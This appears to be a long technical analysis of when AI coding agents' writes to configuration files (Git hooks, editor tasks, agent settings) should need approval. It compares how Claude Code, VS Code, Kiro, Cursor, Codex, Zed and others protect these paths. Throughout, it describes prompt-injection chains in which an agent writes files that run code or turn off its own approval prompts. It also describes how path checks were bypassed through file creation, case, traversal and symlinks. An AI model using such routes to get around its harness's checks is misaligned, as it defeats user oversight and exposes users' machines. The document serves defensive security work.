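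Other triggers leave more time for review. A development container runs new commands only when it starts or rebuilds, and a pre-commit hook runs only at the next commit. If the user reliably inspects the change before then, reviewing it after the write protects them as well as an approval prompt would. The objection therefore limits the argument for requiring approval to writes that can take effect before anyone has reviewed them.

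In practice, this excludes fewer files than one might expect, because the harness usually cannot tell when the user will next commit or rebuild, and a change to a hook inside `.git` appears in no diff. Review could replace approval more fully if the editor delayed the trigger until the user had accepted the edit. GitHub later did something similar for MCP servers by requiring the user to confirm trust in a server before it starts.

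### Marzouk's survey of AI editors

In December 2025 The Hacker News reported a wider survey by Marzouk, who had spent six months looking for flaws in editors with AI agents and in extensions that add agents to ordinary editors. He found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which had received CVE identifiers, in several companies' products, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said several of his attack chains affected every AI editor he tested.

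In each chain, injected text steered the model, the agent made a tool call that the harness approved automatically, and a legitimate feature of the editor then leaked data or ran code. For that last step, Marzouk mostly used features that editors had offered human programmers for years, whereas in Rehberger's case the agent changed a setting that governed the agent itself.

The Hacker News describes three groups of flaws:

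| What the agent wrote | What the editor then did | Products with a CVE identifier | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A JSON file that named an outside schema | Sent project data out with its request for the schema | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie | Copilot and Kiro: no identifier. Claude Code: a security warning |
| The editor's settings file | Ran the program that the new setting named | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed | Claude Code: a security warning |
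| A workspace file that sets options for several folders | Applied settings that led to running code | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code | None reported |

The flaws that ran code depended on automatic approval of file writes. As The Hacker News points out, this was the default for files inside the workspace, so the user did not have to do anything, not even reopen the project. The survey is good evidence for premises 2 and 3 together, because in many products an unapproved write was enough to make the editor run code.

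The same article also reports a flaw in Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent (CVE-2025-61260). At start-up, the program ran the commands in a project's MCP entries without the user's approval, so anyone who could change two files in the repository could choose what it ran.

The survey is limited evidence. It counts the flaws Marzouk chose to look for in products he selected, so it doesn't show how often agents make such writes. He also assumed that injection had succeeded at the start of each chain and didn't measure how often it does. The totals also depend on how companies respond. Anthropic dealt with two of the problems through a security warning, so the report lists no identifier for either in Claude Code, while Cursor received one for each.

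Identifiers and flaws do not match one to one either. The Hacker News lists CVE-2025-53773 under the settings that name a program, while Rehberger's post on the same CVE is about the setting that turned off approval prompts. One missing check on the settings file had at least two consequences. Several of the 24 identifiers also record much the same design decision in different products, so they are not all independent discoveries.

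Marzouk has about ten years' experience in offensive security and currently works at Microsoft, according to Resilient Cyber, a security podcast and newsletter. His survey included GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product. There is no sign that his employment distorted the results, and Copilot appears in all three groups, but a second survey by someone with no ties to these companies would carry more weight. Rehberger and Vervier also reported the problem with settings files, so that finding, at least, does not depend on Marzouk alone.

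Marzouk argues that the problem arises because makers of AI editors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model". An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an editor with tools for building and running code. Its designers could reasonably assume that only the person at the keyboard would change the settings, but that assumption fails once an agent can change them too. Under Marzouk's remedy, which he calls "Secure for AI", developers would design a product with its potential for AI abuse over time in mind, in addition to making it secure by design and by default. They would also recheck whether old editor features are safe when a model may have written the files those features use.

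### Trust in the folder

Another objection is that a second prompt seems redundant, because the user already agreed to let the project run its own configuration when they accepted the Workspace Trust prompt.

Trusting a folder covers its contents as the user found them, not whatever an agent may later write there. Every Copilot session in VS Code takes place in a trusted folder, yet the editor still prompts for approval of shell commands. If trust were enough to allow configuration writes without approval, it would be enough to allow shell commands too.

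Marzouk recommends using AI editors only with trusted projects and files. This removes the project as a source of injected text, but the agent still reads web pages and tool results, which can also contain it. He notes that trusted MCP servers can supply injected text too, because an attacker can breach a server, and even an uncompromised one may pass on text from a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that anyone could have written.

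The objection does limit what needs approval. Tasks and hooks that were in the folder when the user trusted it can keep running as before. Only changes to them need approval, so the prompt should come when the agent tries to write to these files. This argument gives no reason to require approval for reading them.

### An agent that already has a shell

A coding agent can usually run shell commands, so it may seem pointless to guard a file that can only make a command run later. An agent that wanted to run the command could run it directly. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the rule for shell commands in the session:

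| How the harness treats shell commands | What an unapproved configuration write adds | Does the objection succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| It asks before each one | A command that runs without the prompt | No |
| It runs a short list of safe ones and asks about the rest | A command outside the list | No |
| It runs them without asking, inside a sandbox | A command that runs outside the sandbox | No, if the sandbox prevents the shell from making the same write |
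| It runs all of them without asking, with no sandbox | Very little | Yes |

In the first two cases, the user has put a check on commands, and the agent can bypass it by writing to the configuration file. GitHub describes confirmation of sensitive tools as the main defence against injected text and model errors. That defence does little if the agent can get the same result through a tool that needs no confirmation.

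Even a sandboxed agent could write a hook that Git later runs without the sandbox's limits, because the editor and Git usually run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A rule on the write tool prevents this only if the sandboxed shell cannot write the hook either.

The objection is correct in the last case. An agent that may run any command with the user's full access gains almost nothing from writing to `tasks.json`, and a prompt there would mostly give false comfort. A short list of allowed commands can be just as permissive if it lets the agent run any Python program. A configuration change can outlast the session and may take effect after the user has returned to stricter settings, but an agent with an unrestricted shell can make lasting changes in other ways too. Protecting configuration paths therefore makes sense only if commands are also limited.

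### Ordinary source code runs too

The objection that comes closest to defeating the argument is that the same reasoning covers source code, which also runs sooner or later. If a delayed effect is enough to require approval, auto-approval of edits would have to end.

Rehberger writes that, ideally, an agent could not modify any files until a human had approved the change. This rule would have prevented the Copilot flaw, and nobody would need to maintain a list of dangerous files. But it would also bring back the constant prompts that led products to stop asking about edits.

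The argument does not require this, because the third premise covers only files that programs act on without further approval. When the agent proposes to run the tests, the harness still applies its rule for commands, but it cannot do so before Git runs a hook.

The reply has two weaknesses. A prompt for a test command, like one for `npm install`, does not show what the agent has just written, and some users let tests run without a prompt. The argument is still consistent for those users, because they chose not to be asked about test commands, but the test file could still do harm.

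The objection narrows the claim considerably. The four premises show only that some configuration writes bypass a decision the user had reserved, and leave open whether those writes are more dangerous than edits to source code or whether protecting configuration files makes a project safe. The case is clearest for files that change the agent's permissions, because ordinary source code doesn't affect the harness's rules until something runs it.

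The argument is still awkward to apply on machines where an extension runs the tests on every save, because it would require approval for nearly every edit. Few developers would put up with that. They could turn the extension off while the agent works, or run the tests in a sandbox. A developer who does neither has, in effect, given the agent permission to run code whenever it saves a file. Many will not have realised this, since they probably installed the extension when only they were saving files.

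## Which paths coding tools protect, and what happens in each mode

A harness cannot work through the four premises for every edit. It needs a simpler rule, and in nearly every product that rule looks at the file's path. Products use three designs:

- a fixed list of protected paths, built into the harness, which users cannot shorten
- patterns that users can edit, usually starting from the vendor's defaults
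- a default of asking before every write, which users then relax

Many products combine two of these. The vendors also revise their rules often, sometimes within weeks, so the date of each page matters.

### Claude Code's fixed list

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* named ten protected directories and 37 protected file names. The table groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Directories | Files |
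|---|---|---|
| Git and commit hooks | `.git`, `.config/git`, `.husky` | `.gitconfig`, `.gitmodules`, `.pre-commit-config.yaml`, four spellings of the Lefthook file |
| Editors and development containers | `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.devcontainer` | `.devcontainer.json` |
| Shell start-up | None | `.bashrc`, `.zshrc`, `.profile`, `.envrc` and eight others |
| Packages and builds | `.cargo`, `.yarn`, `.mvn` | `.npmrc`, `.yarnrc`, `.pnpmfile.cjs`, `.bazelrc`, `gradle-wrapper.properties` and eight others |
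| Search and type checking | None | `.ripgreprc`, `pyrightconfig.json` |
| The agent itself | `.claude` | `.mcp.json`, `.claude.json` |

Husky, pre-commit and Lefthook let a team manage its Git hooks through ordinary tracked files, so a list that covered only `.git` would miss those files. Anthropic presumably included the settings file for ripgrep, a search program, because ripgrep has an option that runs another program on each file before searching it.

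By late November, Anthropic had added several more protected paths. They include any folder from which the user has loaded a plug-in, because Claude Code reloads and runs the code there whenever a file changes. They also include the stored copy of an organisation's managed settings and any settings or MCP file that the user named when starting the session. In September, the only exception within `.claude` was the folder where Claude Code keeps its own working copies of the repository. By November, Anthropic had also exempted the session's plan files and the Markdown files in which the agent keeps notes for later sessions.

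A protected path gets a different outcome in each permission mode:

| Mode | Ordinary edit in the project | Write to a protected path |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `acceptEdits` | Allowed | Asks the user |
| `plan` | Blocked until the user approves the plan | Goes to the model reviewer if auto mode is available during planning; otherwise asks the user |
| `auto` | Allowed | Goes to the model reviewer |
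| `dontAsk` | Denied unless a rule or hook approves it | Denied |
| `bypassPermissions` | Allowed | Allowed |

Protected writes also go through in plan mode if the user started the session in a way that makes bypass mode available. By November, Anthropic had limited this behavior to interactive terminal sessions.

The `auto` row applies to the most Claude Code users, because in version 2.1.283 or later, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode on every plan unless the user chooses otherwise. In this mode, a second model decides whether to allow a write to `.git/hooks` or `.vscode/tasks.json`, and the user sees no prompt. Users who want a person to decide can switch to Manual or `acceptEdits`, or start the session with `--restricted`, which prevents the second model from approving protected writes.

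### Why an allow rule does not pre-approve these writes

Adding the allow rule `Edit(.claude/**)` to a settings file has no effect, because Claude Code checks the protected paths before it checks the allow rules in settings files. Writes to `.claude` still go to the user or the reviewer, depending on the mode.

Anthropic documents this order without explaining it, but the likely reason is that a project's allow rules are stored in `.claude/settings.json`, which is itself a protected file and often part of the repository. If those rules could approve writes to protected paths, a stranger's repository could include one that lets the agent rewrite its own settings. A single approved edit could also allow writes to the whole folder in every later session.

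The user can still avoid repeated prompts for `.claude` during one session. In September the prompt included an option to let Claude edit its own settings until the session ended. By November it had separate options for the project's `.claude` folder and the one in the user's home directory, which makes sense because the one in the home directory affects every project on the machine.

A scripted run started with `claude -p` begins in Manual mode by default. With no user present to answer prompts, Claude Code refuses any call that would need one. Developers normally add allow rules to avoid these refusals, but these rules don't work for protected paths. A script that needs the agent to edit `.vscode` has to get approval another way, such as through a hook.

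Deny and ask rules work in every mode, including bypass mode. A user who writes an ask rule for `.git` will therefore still be prompted in bypass mode, even though Anthropic's own list of protected paths no longer triggers prompts there.

### Bypass mode from May to November 2026

Anthropic's list of protected paths has given no protection in bypass mode since at least May, when the company warned that the mode skipped every prompt, including those for writes to `.git`, `.claude`, `.vscode`, `.idea` and `.husky`. The only exceptions were attempts to delete the file system root or the user's home folder.

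By September, the list of protected paths was much longer and bypass mode had more exceptions. In that mode, Claude Code still asked before making calls that matched an ask rule or using some tools that an organisation had marked for approval. None of the exceptions covered protected paths.

Claude Code added one protection and relaxed another in November. If the user turns on a setting that blocks writes outside the working directories, Claude Code now also refuses edits to its settings files in every mode, including bypass. From version 2.1.311, a user in bypass mode can turn off even the prompt before dangerous deletions.

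Allowing these writes is consistent with the argument for approval, which doesn't apply to a user who has turned off every prompt. But a user may turn off prompts for one long task and forget that a Git hook added during the task will remain after it ends. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated containers and virtual machines, where such a hook could do little harm.

### VS Code's editable patterns

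VS Code's `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove` setting lets users decide which edits need approval. It holds a list of file patterns, each marked `true` (save without asking) or `false` (ask first). The example in VS Code's guide to reviewing changes approves edits to all files except those named `.env` and JSON files in `.vscode` folders.

That example is not necessarily the default. The guide does not print the built-in list, although GitHub did describe the 2025 fix as a prompt before edits to sensitive files such as configuration. The closest published list comes from a different product. CoCo, the coding agent of the data company Snowflake, has a desktop version with a sandbox setting of exactly the same name as VS Code's, so it probably shares code with the editor. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, an undated page, gives these defaults for edits that need approval:

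- JSON files in `.vscode`, and everything in `.git`
- "critical" project files, including `package.json`, `package-lock.json`, `.env` and `build.rs`
- workspace files that end in `.code-workspace`, and project files for Microsoft's build tools, such as `*.csproj` and `*.props`

VS Code's own defaults may be similar, but a developer who relies on them should check the setting in the installed version.

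Some settings let an agent skip the patterns. VS Code offers three permission levels in a Copilot session. Manual, the default, applies the patterns, and Allow all ignores them. Under Assisted permissions, a model evaluates each tool call, and the user sees only the calls it does not approve. The guide does not specify whether this model may approve an edit that a pattern marks for confirmation. Autopilot, a mode in which the agent continues until it judges the task complete, also ignores the patterns.

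If a user has the agent work in a separate copy of the repository, called a worktree, the session always runs under Allow all. A global setting can also turn off approval in every workspace.

A saved approval for the exact file also skips the prompt, and it survives a restart if the user chose Always Allow. For example, a user might choose Always Allow when the agent asks to change the indentation in `.vscode/settings.json`. A month later, the agent could change the formatter's path in the same file without a prompt, even though that edit makes the editor run a different program. Claude Code avoids this by ending its approval for `.claude` with the session. VS Code also offers to approve whole folders, but its guide mentions only exact-file approvals as a way to bypass the patterns, which suggests that a folder approval does not bypass them.

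### Why the order of patterns matters

In Snowflake's CoCo, when several patterns match a file, the last one in the list wins. The three patterns in VS Code's example show what this means in practice:

1. `**/*`: save without asking
2. `**/.vscode/*.json`: ask
3. `**/.env`: ask

The symbol `*` stands for any characters within one name, and `**/` for any number of folders, including none. Pattern 1 therefore matches every file. The path `.vscode/tasks.json` matches patterns 1 and 2, and the later pattern applies, so the harness prompts for approval. The same happens with `.env`, which matches patterns 1 and 3. The harness saves `src/primes.py` and `package.json` without prompting, because only pattern 1 matches them.

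Swapping patterns 1 and 2 makes the harness save the edit to the task file without asking, because the file still matches both patterns but `**/*` now comes later. The result for `.env` doesn't change because its pattern is still last, so a developer who tested only `.env` would conclude that the new list worked.

Other products would treat the same patterns differently:

| Path | Last match wins, original order | Last match wins, patterns 1 and 2 swapped | First match wins, original order | Strictest match wins, either order |
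|---|---|---|---|---|
| `src/primes.py` | Saves | Saves | Saves | Saves |
| `package.json` | Saves | Saves | Saves | Saves |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Asks | Saves | Saves | Asks |
| `.env` | Asks | Asks | Saves | Asks |

Junie, the coding agent from JetBrains, reads its rules from top to bottom and stops at the first match, according to JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist*. With the original order, it would always stop at `**/*` and never ask for approval. A team that moves its pattern list from one product to another could lose all its protection without seeing an error message.

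Claude Code, Kiro and Zed avoid the problem by applying the strictest of the user's rules that match. The order of the rules has no effect, so a careless addition at the end of the list cannot cancel an earlier restriction. However, a narrow exception cannot override a broad restriction. Kiro handles this with an `exclude` field, which lets one rule cover a whole folder except for certain files.

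CoCo's patterns apply as described under Default Approvals, but Bypass Approvals overrides them. Auto mode, still in preview, treats workspace edits as routine and runs them without asking, although ask rules still apply. Snowflake does not explain whether its default patterns count as ask rules, so it is unclear whether Auto mode protects `.git`. The approval mode applies to the whole machine, so a user who switches to Bypass Approvals for one experiment also removes the prompts in every other project.

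### Kiro separates writes it refuses from writes it asks about

Kiro, an editor and command-line agent from Amazon's cloud division AWS, has the most elaborate fixed rules. In AWS's *Permissions*, updated on 18 November 2026, they have three tiers:

| Outcome | Paths |
|---|---|
| Always refuses | Kiro's permission settings, `.kiroignore`, the MCP configuration of installed add-ons, and Kiro's own stored state |
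| Always asks | `.git/**`, `.vscode/**`, `*.code-workspace`, and the folders under `.kiro` for agents, hooks, workflows and add-ons |
| Asks only until the user trusts the workspace | Steering files (Kiro's instruction files), skills, and some other folders under `.kiro` |

The top row covers edits that could let an agent turn off its own approval prompts, as in Rehberger's Copilot case. Claude Code would ask the user about such an edit or let a model decide. Kiro refuses, so a user who wants the change has to make it by hand. `.kiroignore` is in the same row because it determines which files the agent may not read.

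Allow rules can't remove the prompts in the middle row, except for trusted projects in AWS's own cloud sandbox. A model can't answer them either. In Kiro's "Approve for me" mode, a model approves actions it classifies as safe, but only when no rule covers them, and the built-in prompts are rules. Kiro and Claude Code both have a fixed list and a model reviewer, but the clearest difference between them is that the reviewer can approve a new Git hook in Claude Code's auto mode and can't in Kiro. The drawback for Kiro's users is that a long task can stop until they respond.

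AWS's rules have become stricter. In June 2026 AWS listed only `.git`, Kiro's agents and hooks, and `.kiroignore` as paths that always needed approval. A separate page, AWS's *Privacy and security*, updated on 4 August, includes `.vscode` and any file named `mcp.json`. The two pages may describe different parts of the product.

The August page also describes how Kiro uses both approval and review. In Supervised mode, Kiro saves ordinary edits and asks the user to accept or reject them at the end of the agent's turn. For protected paths, it asks before saving in both Supervised mode and the more independent Autopilot mode. If the user says no, the agent skips that write and continues the task.

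### Junie, Codex and Cursor

Junie protects build scripts, such as `pom.xml` and `build.gradle.kts`, and "hidden or configuration files", according to the JetBrains page, dated 30 November 2026. JetBrains gives no complete list. Junie makes ordinary edits without approval, at least in the version for the ReSharper extension, according to JetBrains' *AI Assistant. Junie options*.

Unlike Claude Code, Junie lets users pre-approve protected files by adding a rule to an allowlist. The allowlist is in the user's home folder, so a cloned repository cannot supply its own, which reduces the risk. Junie also has a "brave mode" setting that runs all potentially sensitive actions without approval, but JetBrains advises against using it.

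OpenAI's Codex keeps its protected paths read-only rather than asking the user to approve writes. According to Vaughan's (2026) April article, *Codex CLI Split Permissions*, these paths are `.git`, `.codex`, and, where `.git` is only a pointer, the Git folder it points to. They stay read-only even inside folders the agent can otherwise write to, whatever the user's own policy allows. The *linux sandbox* notes in OpenAI's repository give the same three paths as examples.

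This list is very short and has no entry for `.vscode` or `.devcontainer`, so the defaults protect Git and Codex itself but not the editor's task file. Users can add paths to the list. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project writable, keeps `.devcontainer` read-only and denies access to `.env` files.

Cursor documents the least. In May 2026 it said that the agent's edits save at once but that configuration files, "like workspace settings", need approval first. It did not list those files. It also warned against its Run Everything mode, which skips all safety checks. Tech Dev Notes' *Run Modes* (2026), a copy of Cursor's own page from June, describes Cursor's run modes as rules for shell commands, MCP tools and web requests. The list does not include file edits, so it is unclear which modes, if any, remove the prompt for configuration files.

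Cursor's forum provides some further details, though a forum answer is weaker evidence than a manual. According to a reply in *New Version 3.14.7 , why so many confirmation?*, Cursor asks before editing any file it does not consider part of the open workspace, even under Run Everything, and users can turn this check off. The check does not protect hook or task files inside the project. Cursor once had a separate switch for protecting dotfiles, whose names start with a full stop, but a user of a February 2026 version could no longer find it. According to a reply in *Dotfile protection setting gone?*, Cursor had merged it into more general rules.

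These gaps matter more in Cursor than they would in VS Code because Cursor leaves Workspace Trust off by default, so the user may not have been asked whether they trust the folder either.

### Zed, Mistral Vibe and SourceCraft

Zed asks before every write by default, so it needs a list of protected paths only if the user changes that default. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, as of March 2026, a user can change the default to `allow`, which lets the agent edit `.git/hooks` and `.vscode/tasks.json` without asking. Zed then prompts only for writes to its own settings folders and to any path for which the user has written a stricter rule.

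It is easy to write rules that miss configuration files, as Zed's own example of protecting sensitive files shows. The example denies edits to `.env` files and private keys, but automatically approves edits to any path ending in `.md`, `.txt` or `.json`. That includes `.vscode/tasks.json`, which Zed reads, as well as `package.json`, `.mcp.json` and `AGENTS.md`. The example is meant to protect secrets, which JSON files seldom contain, but most of these products also use JSON files to store the commands they run.

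Mistral's Vibe Code also concentrates on secrets. Its default agent approves edits automatically, but Vibe requires the user's approval before the agent reads or edits `.env` or `.envrc`, unless the user has put the file on an allowlist. Only the trusted-folders question covers Vibe's own project configuration, in `.vibe`, and Vibe saves a yes answer. Mistral recommends reviewing the configuration again whenever it changes, but its page doesn't describe any prompt that alerts the user to a change.

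In SourceCraft's Code Assistant for VS Code, a user who lets the assistant write without asking can use a separate switch to choose whether this includes protected files. These are files in the assistant's own `.codeassistant` folder, files covered by its ignore list, and configuration files such as `package.json` and `tsconfig.json` "if they contain Code Assistant settings". The harness apparently checks the contents of these configuration files, while the other products use fixed lists and patterns that match only the path.

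### How long the list should be

The vendors broadly agree about Git and editor settings, with Codex and Zed the main exceptions. The vendors disagree most about package manifests. Snowflake and JetBrains ask before editing some of them. Claude Code protects package manager settings, such as `.npmrc`, but not `package.json`, and Kiro's list includes neither.

Snowflake has the stronger argument on safety, because `package.json` can contain installation scripts. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can edit this file without review. When the agent then proposes to install the dependencies, a model reviews the command, but its default rules allow installing any dependencies the file declares. The reviewing model also receives the agent's earlier edits, so it may detect a suspicious script. No rule requires a person to review the edit or the installation.

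Anthropic has the stronger argument on convenience. Agents edit `package.json` whenever they add a dependency or rename a test command, and users who approve ten harmless edits will probably approve the eleventh. How often a list interrupts people depends on how often agents edit the files on it, and hardly at all on its length. All 37 file names in Claude Code's September list may well cause fewer prompts than `package.json` alone would. Adding even one frequently edited file therefore calls for more caution than keeping a long list of rarely edited ones.

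A better rule would require approval only when an edit changes the scripts that run during installation. SourceCraft's condition shows that a harness can check a file's content, though it looks for the assistant's settings, not commands. Until a product offers a similar check for scripts, a team that seldom changes its dependencies can tolerate Snowflake's rule, but a team that changes them daily would do better to control the installation command.

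Lock files, which record the exact version of each dependency, are an easier case. Package managers normally write them, so an agent has little reason to edit `package-lock.json` directly, and asking for approval would rarely interrupt the user.

The vendors' lists mostly leave instruction files unprotected. Neither Claude Code's list nor Vaughan's account of Codex includes `AGENTS.md`, and Claude Code exempts the Markdown notes that its agent keeps for later sessions. This approach suits files that change often and only influence the model.

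In Claude Code's auto mode, the model reviewer reads `CLAUDE.md` along with the user's messages, and the agent can edit that file without review. The agent's edits can therefore reach both the model that proposes a Git hook and the model that decides whether to allow it. People who rely on auto mode have more reason to want a prompt before edits to `CLAUDE.md` than people who answer the prompts themselves. An ask rule for that file would add the prompt.

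Until the user trusts the workspace, Kiro asks for approval before writing to steering files. After that it stops asking, which means fewer prompts in everyday work, but also lets the agent copy injected text into those files without approval.

Claude Code, Codex and Kiro each protect their own settings folder (`.claude`, `.codex` and `.kiro`, respectively), but none lists the folders of the other two. If a developer uses two of these agents on one project, one can edit the other's settings without a prompt. Any vendor could fix this by adding a few folder names to its list, and users would rarely notice the change.

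The final table compares the products in a mode that saves ordinary edits without asking. This mode is a default of `allow` in Zed and Manual permissions in VS Code. "Not listed" means that the vendor names its protected paths and this file is not among them. "Not stated" means that the documentation does not specify whether the file is protected.

| Product and date of the rules | `.git` | `.vscode` | The agent's own settings | Package manifests | Instruction files | `.env` |
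|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Asks | Asks | Asks | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| VS Code with Copilot, undated | Not stated | Asks about JSON files, in the example | Asks if a JSON file in `.vscode`, in the example | Not stated | Not stated | Asks, in the example |
| Cursor, May 2026 | Not stated | Asks about workspace settings | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
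| Codex, April 2026 | Read-only | Not listed | Read-only | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Kiro, November 2026 | Asks | Asks | Refuses for permissions, asks for agents and hooks | Not listed | Asks until the user trusts the workspace | Not listed |
| Junie CLI, November 2026 | Asks, if hidden folders count | Asks, if hidden folders count | Not stated | Asks about some build scripts | Not stated | Asks, as a hidden file |
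| Zed, March 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Asks | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Snowflake CoCo, undated | Asks | Asks about JSON files | Not stated | Asks about `package.json` and others | Not stated | Asks |
| Mistral Vibe Code, undated | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Asks |
| SourceCraft, undated | Not stated | Not stated | Asks | Asks if the file contains the assistant's settings | Not stated | Not stated |

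## How a check on file paths can be incomplete

A list of protected paths helps only if the harness checks every write against it. Saltzer and Schroeder included this general rule, which they called complete mediation, among the eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a later commentary, calls complete mediation the core of access control today.

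The 1975 paper dealt with shared computers, where the system had to keep users out of each other's files. A coding agent usually runs under its user's own account, so unless a sandbox limits it, the operating system lets it write wherever the user can. The harness therefore has to enforce the stricter rule for protected paths itself.

Complete mediation requires a harness to check every operation that can change a protected file, every way of spelling the file's path, and every tool that can reach it. Vendors have found and fixed several gaps in their checks of operations and spellings. Writes by shell commands, scripts and MCP servers are harder to check, and a check in the edit tool does not catch them.

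### Creating a file that did not exist

In 2025, Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited a dotfile, but not before it created one. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-54135, reports that if a project had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, injected text could lead the agent to create that file, and the attacker could then run code on the user's machine without approval. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

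This exception probably applied to most Cursor projects in 2025, since MCP configuration was rare in the repositories that Galster and colleagues examined. The prompt for editing `.cursor/mcp.json` would not have appeared in a project that lacked the file.

MITRE rates the severity 8.6 out of 10 and describes the attack as complex but needing no action by the user. CISA reported no known exploitation on the day the record appeared.

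The record for the Cursor flaw classifies a missing approval as command injection, as does the record for Rehberger's Copilot flaw. Microsoft uses a similar label for CVE-2025-62222, a flaw in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code that it fixed in version 0.32.5. That label alone does not show whether the flaw involved an unchecked write. A developer who searches vulnerability databases only for path-handling errors will miss the Cursor flaw, and perhaps others like it.

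### Copying, moving and missing folders

An agent can change what a protected path contains by copying or moving a file there, as well as by creating or editing one. It can also delete a file already there, such as a hook that blocks dangerous commands.

Zed's agent has separate tools for these operations. Feldman's *Harden tool authorization* describes a change to Zed's code, number 48641, that extended the protection of Zed's own settings folders to all of them. Before the change, only the two editing tools checked specially for those folders. The tools for saving, copying, moving and deleting, and for creating folders, applied only the user's general rules.

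Even in the editing tools, the checks ran in the wrong order. If the user's rules allowed an edit, the old code returned before checking for settings folders. In the new code, Zed prompts the user before editing a settings path even if a rule allows the edit. A separate setting, `always_allow_tool_actions`, still skips the prompt.

A check on a copy or move should cover both paths, because the destination receives new content and a move also removes the file from its old location. Zed already compared both paths with the user's rules, but it recorded only the source path when it asked for approval. It now records both, and an "always allow" answer covers the closest folder that contains both.

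That answer can approve more than the user expects. In one of Feldman's tests, moving a file from a project's `src` folder to its `dst` folder produces a pattern that covers the whole project. A user who meant to approve one move has then approved later moves almost anywhere in the project, though Zed still asks about its settings folders.

Zed also protects its global settings folder, which is normally outside the project, but the old code could miss paths in that folder that did not exist yet. To recognise a path there, it asked the operating system for the path's full, resolved form. That request fails if the file does not exist, and the old code then skipped the comparison. A later check on files outside the project would usually have caught the write, but only because the checks happened to run in that order.

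The new code moves up from the requested path to the nearest folder that exists, resolves that folder, and adds the missing names back. One test uses a settings file inside three nested folders that don't exist and confirms that Zed still recognises it. Another confirms that Zed does not flag an unrelated file in a temporary folder.

Feldman writes that some tools had begun resolving paths or going through folders before the user authorised anything. The old copying code set up the copy before waiting for the user's answer, which may have let the copy begin early. The change also makes all of this work wait for the user's approval.

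Zed's two editing tools used to have separate copies of the approval code. Each looked up the user's rules under its own name, so a rule written for one did not necessarily apply to the other. They now share one function and one name. A harness is easier to keep complete if every file tool has to go through the same function, because developers don't have to remember to add a separate check for each new tool.

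### One file, several spellings

A path check compares text, but more than one path can lead to the same file. Two months after the record about new dotfiles, Cursor had to fix a second flaw in the same protection. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-59944, reports that Cursor's check for sensitive files was case-sensitive. Many file systems ignore case, including the usual ones on Windows and macOS. On those systems, a path with different capitalization did not match Cursor's list but still opened the protected file.

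The flaw affected versions up to 1.6.23, and Cursor fixed it in 1.7. A developer who tested the check on Linux, where file names are normally case-sensitive, would have seen nothing wrong.

The general remedy is path normalisation, which converts every spelling of a path to one standard form before any comparison. For example, `..` stands for the folder above, so `src/../primes.py` and `primes.py` normally lead to the same file. In a path traversal flaw, elements like `..` take a program outside the folder it was supposed to stay in.

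Copilot has had at least two flaws of this kind. *CVE-2025-62449* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a path traversal flaw in the Copilot Chat extension that let an attacker bypass a security feature, and rates it medium severity (6.8). A second flaw, CVE-2026-45482, followed in June 2026, according to stack.watch's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft fixed it in version 1.123.2 and reported no exploitation.

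INCIBE and Microsoft disagree about which version fixed the 2025 flaw. INCIBE lists only versions before 0.32.0 as vulnerable, while Microsoft (2025) names 0.32.5, dated 11 November, as the security update. Microsoft made the fix, so its version number is safer to follow.

For a related flaw, CVE-2025-62453, Microsoft identifies the security feature that an attacker could bypass as VS Code's protections for sensitive files. An attacker with access to the repository would place a malicious file in it and wait for the user to ask Copilot to review that file. VS Code already had prompts for sensitive files by then, so the flaw bypassed an existing check.

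Windows adds more ways to spell the same path. A long folder name also has a short form, dating from when file names were limited to eight letters, and a drive such as `C:\` has several network-style equivalents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has recognised these spellings since version 2.1.292 when a command would delete the user's home folder or a whole drive. That check covers deletion rather than the list of protected paths, but the problem is the same.

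A comparison can fail if the harness normalises only one of the two paths. When Zed's code resolves a path on Windows, the result has a prefix that ordinary paths lack. The old code resolved only the path that the agent had requested. The revised code also resolves the location of the global settings folder before comparing, and it strips the prefix.

### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another path. A program that opens the link normally gets the file or folder at that path. Ordinary projects often use links, for instance to give the newest version of the documentation a fixed name.

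Cleaning up the text of a path does not reveal whether it contains a link. Teaching slides on agent permissions from UT Austin give the example of an agent that may use only the folder `/repo`. The agent requests `exports/latest`, which looks harmless and contains no `..`, but `latest` is a link to `/private/payroll`, outside the permitted folder. The harness has to follow the link before checking whether the path is inside `/repo`, and it should then reject the request.

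Claude Code has needed at least two fixes for links. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) reports that versions below 1.0.120 ignored links when checking deny rules, so the agent could reach a denied file through a link. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) reported that deny rules again failed for files that the agent read through links. A write check that compares only names would fail in the same way. The second advisory came within about four months of the first, which suggests that correcting the check in one place was not enough.

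Anthropic currently documents a symlink check for writes. If the agent asks to write to an ordinary path that leads to a protected one, Claude Code prompts the user, even in auto mode, where the model reviewer normally handles protected paths. Anthropic does not explain this exception, but a likely reason is that legitimate work rarely requires reaching a protected path through a symlink, so a person should review the attempt.

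A path check can also miss an edit when the settings file is itself a link. Many developers keep their personal settings in a separate repository and make the settings file a link to the copy there. Editing that copy changes the settings, but its path may look unimportant and the agent's request contains no link. Claude Code now protects the file that a linked settings file points to, and prompts the user when the agent tries to write to it.

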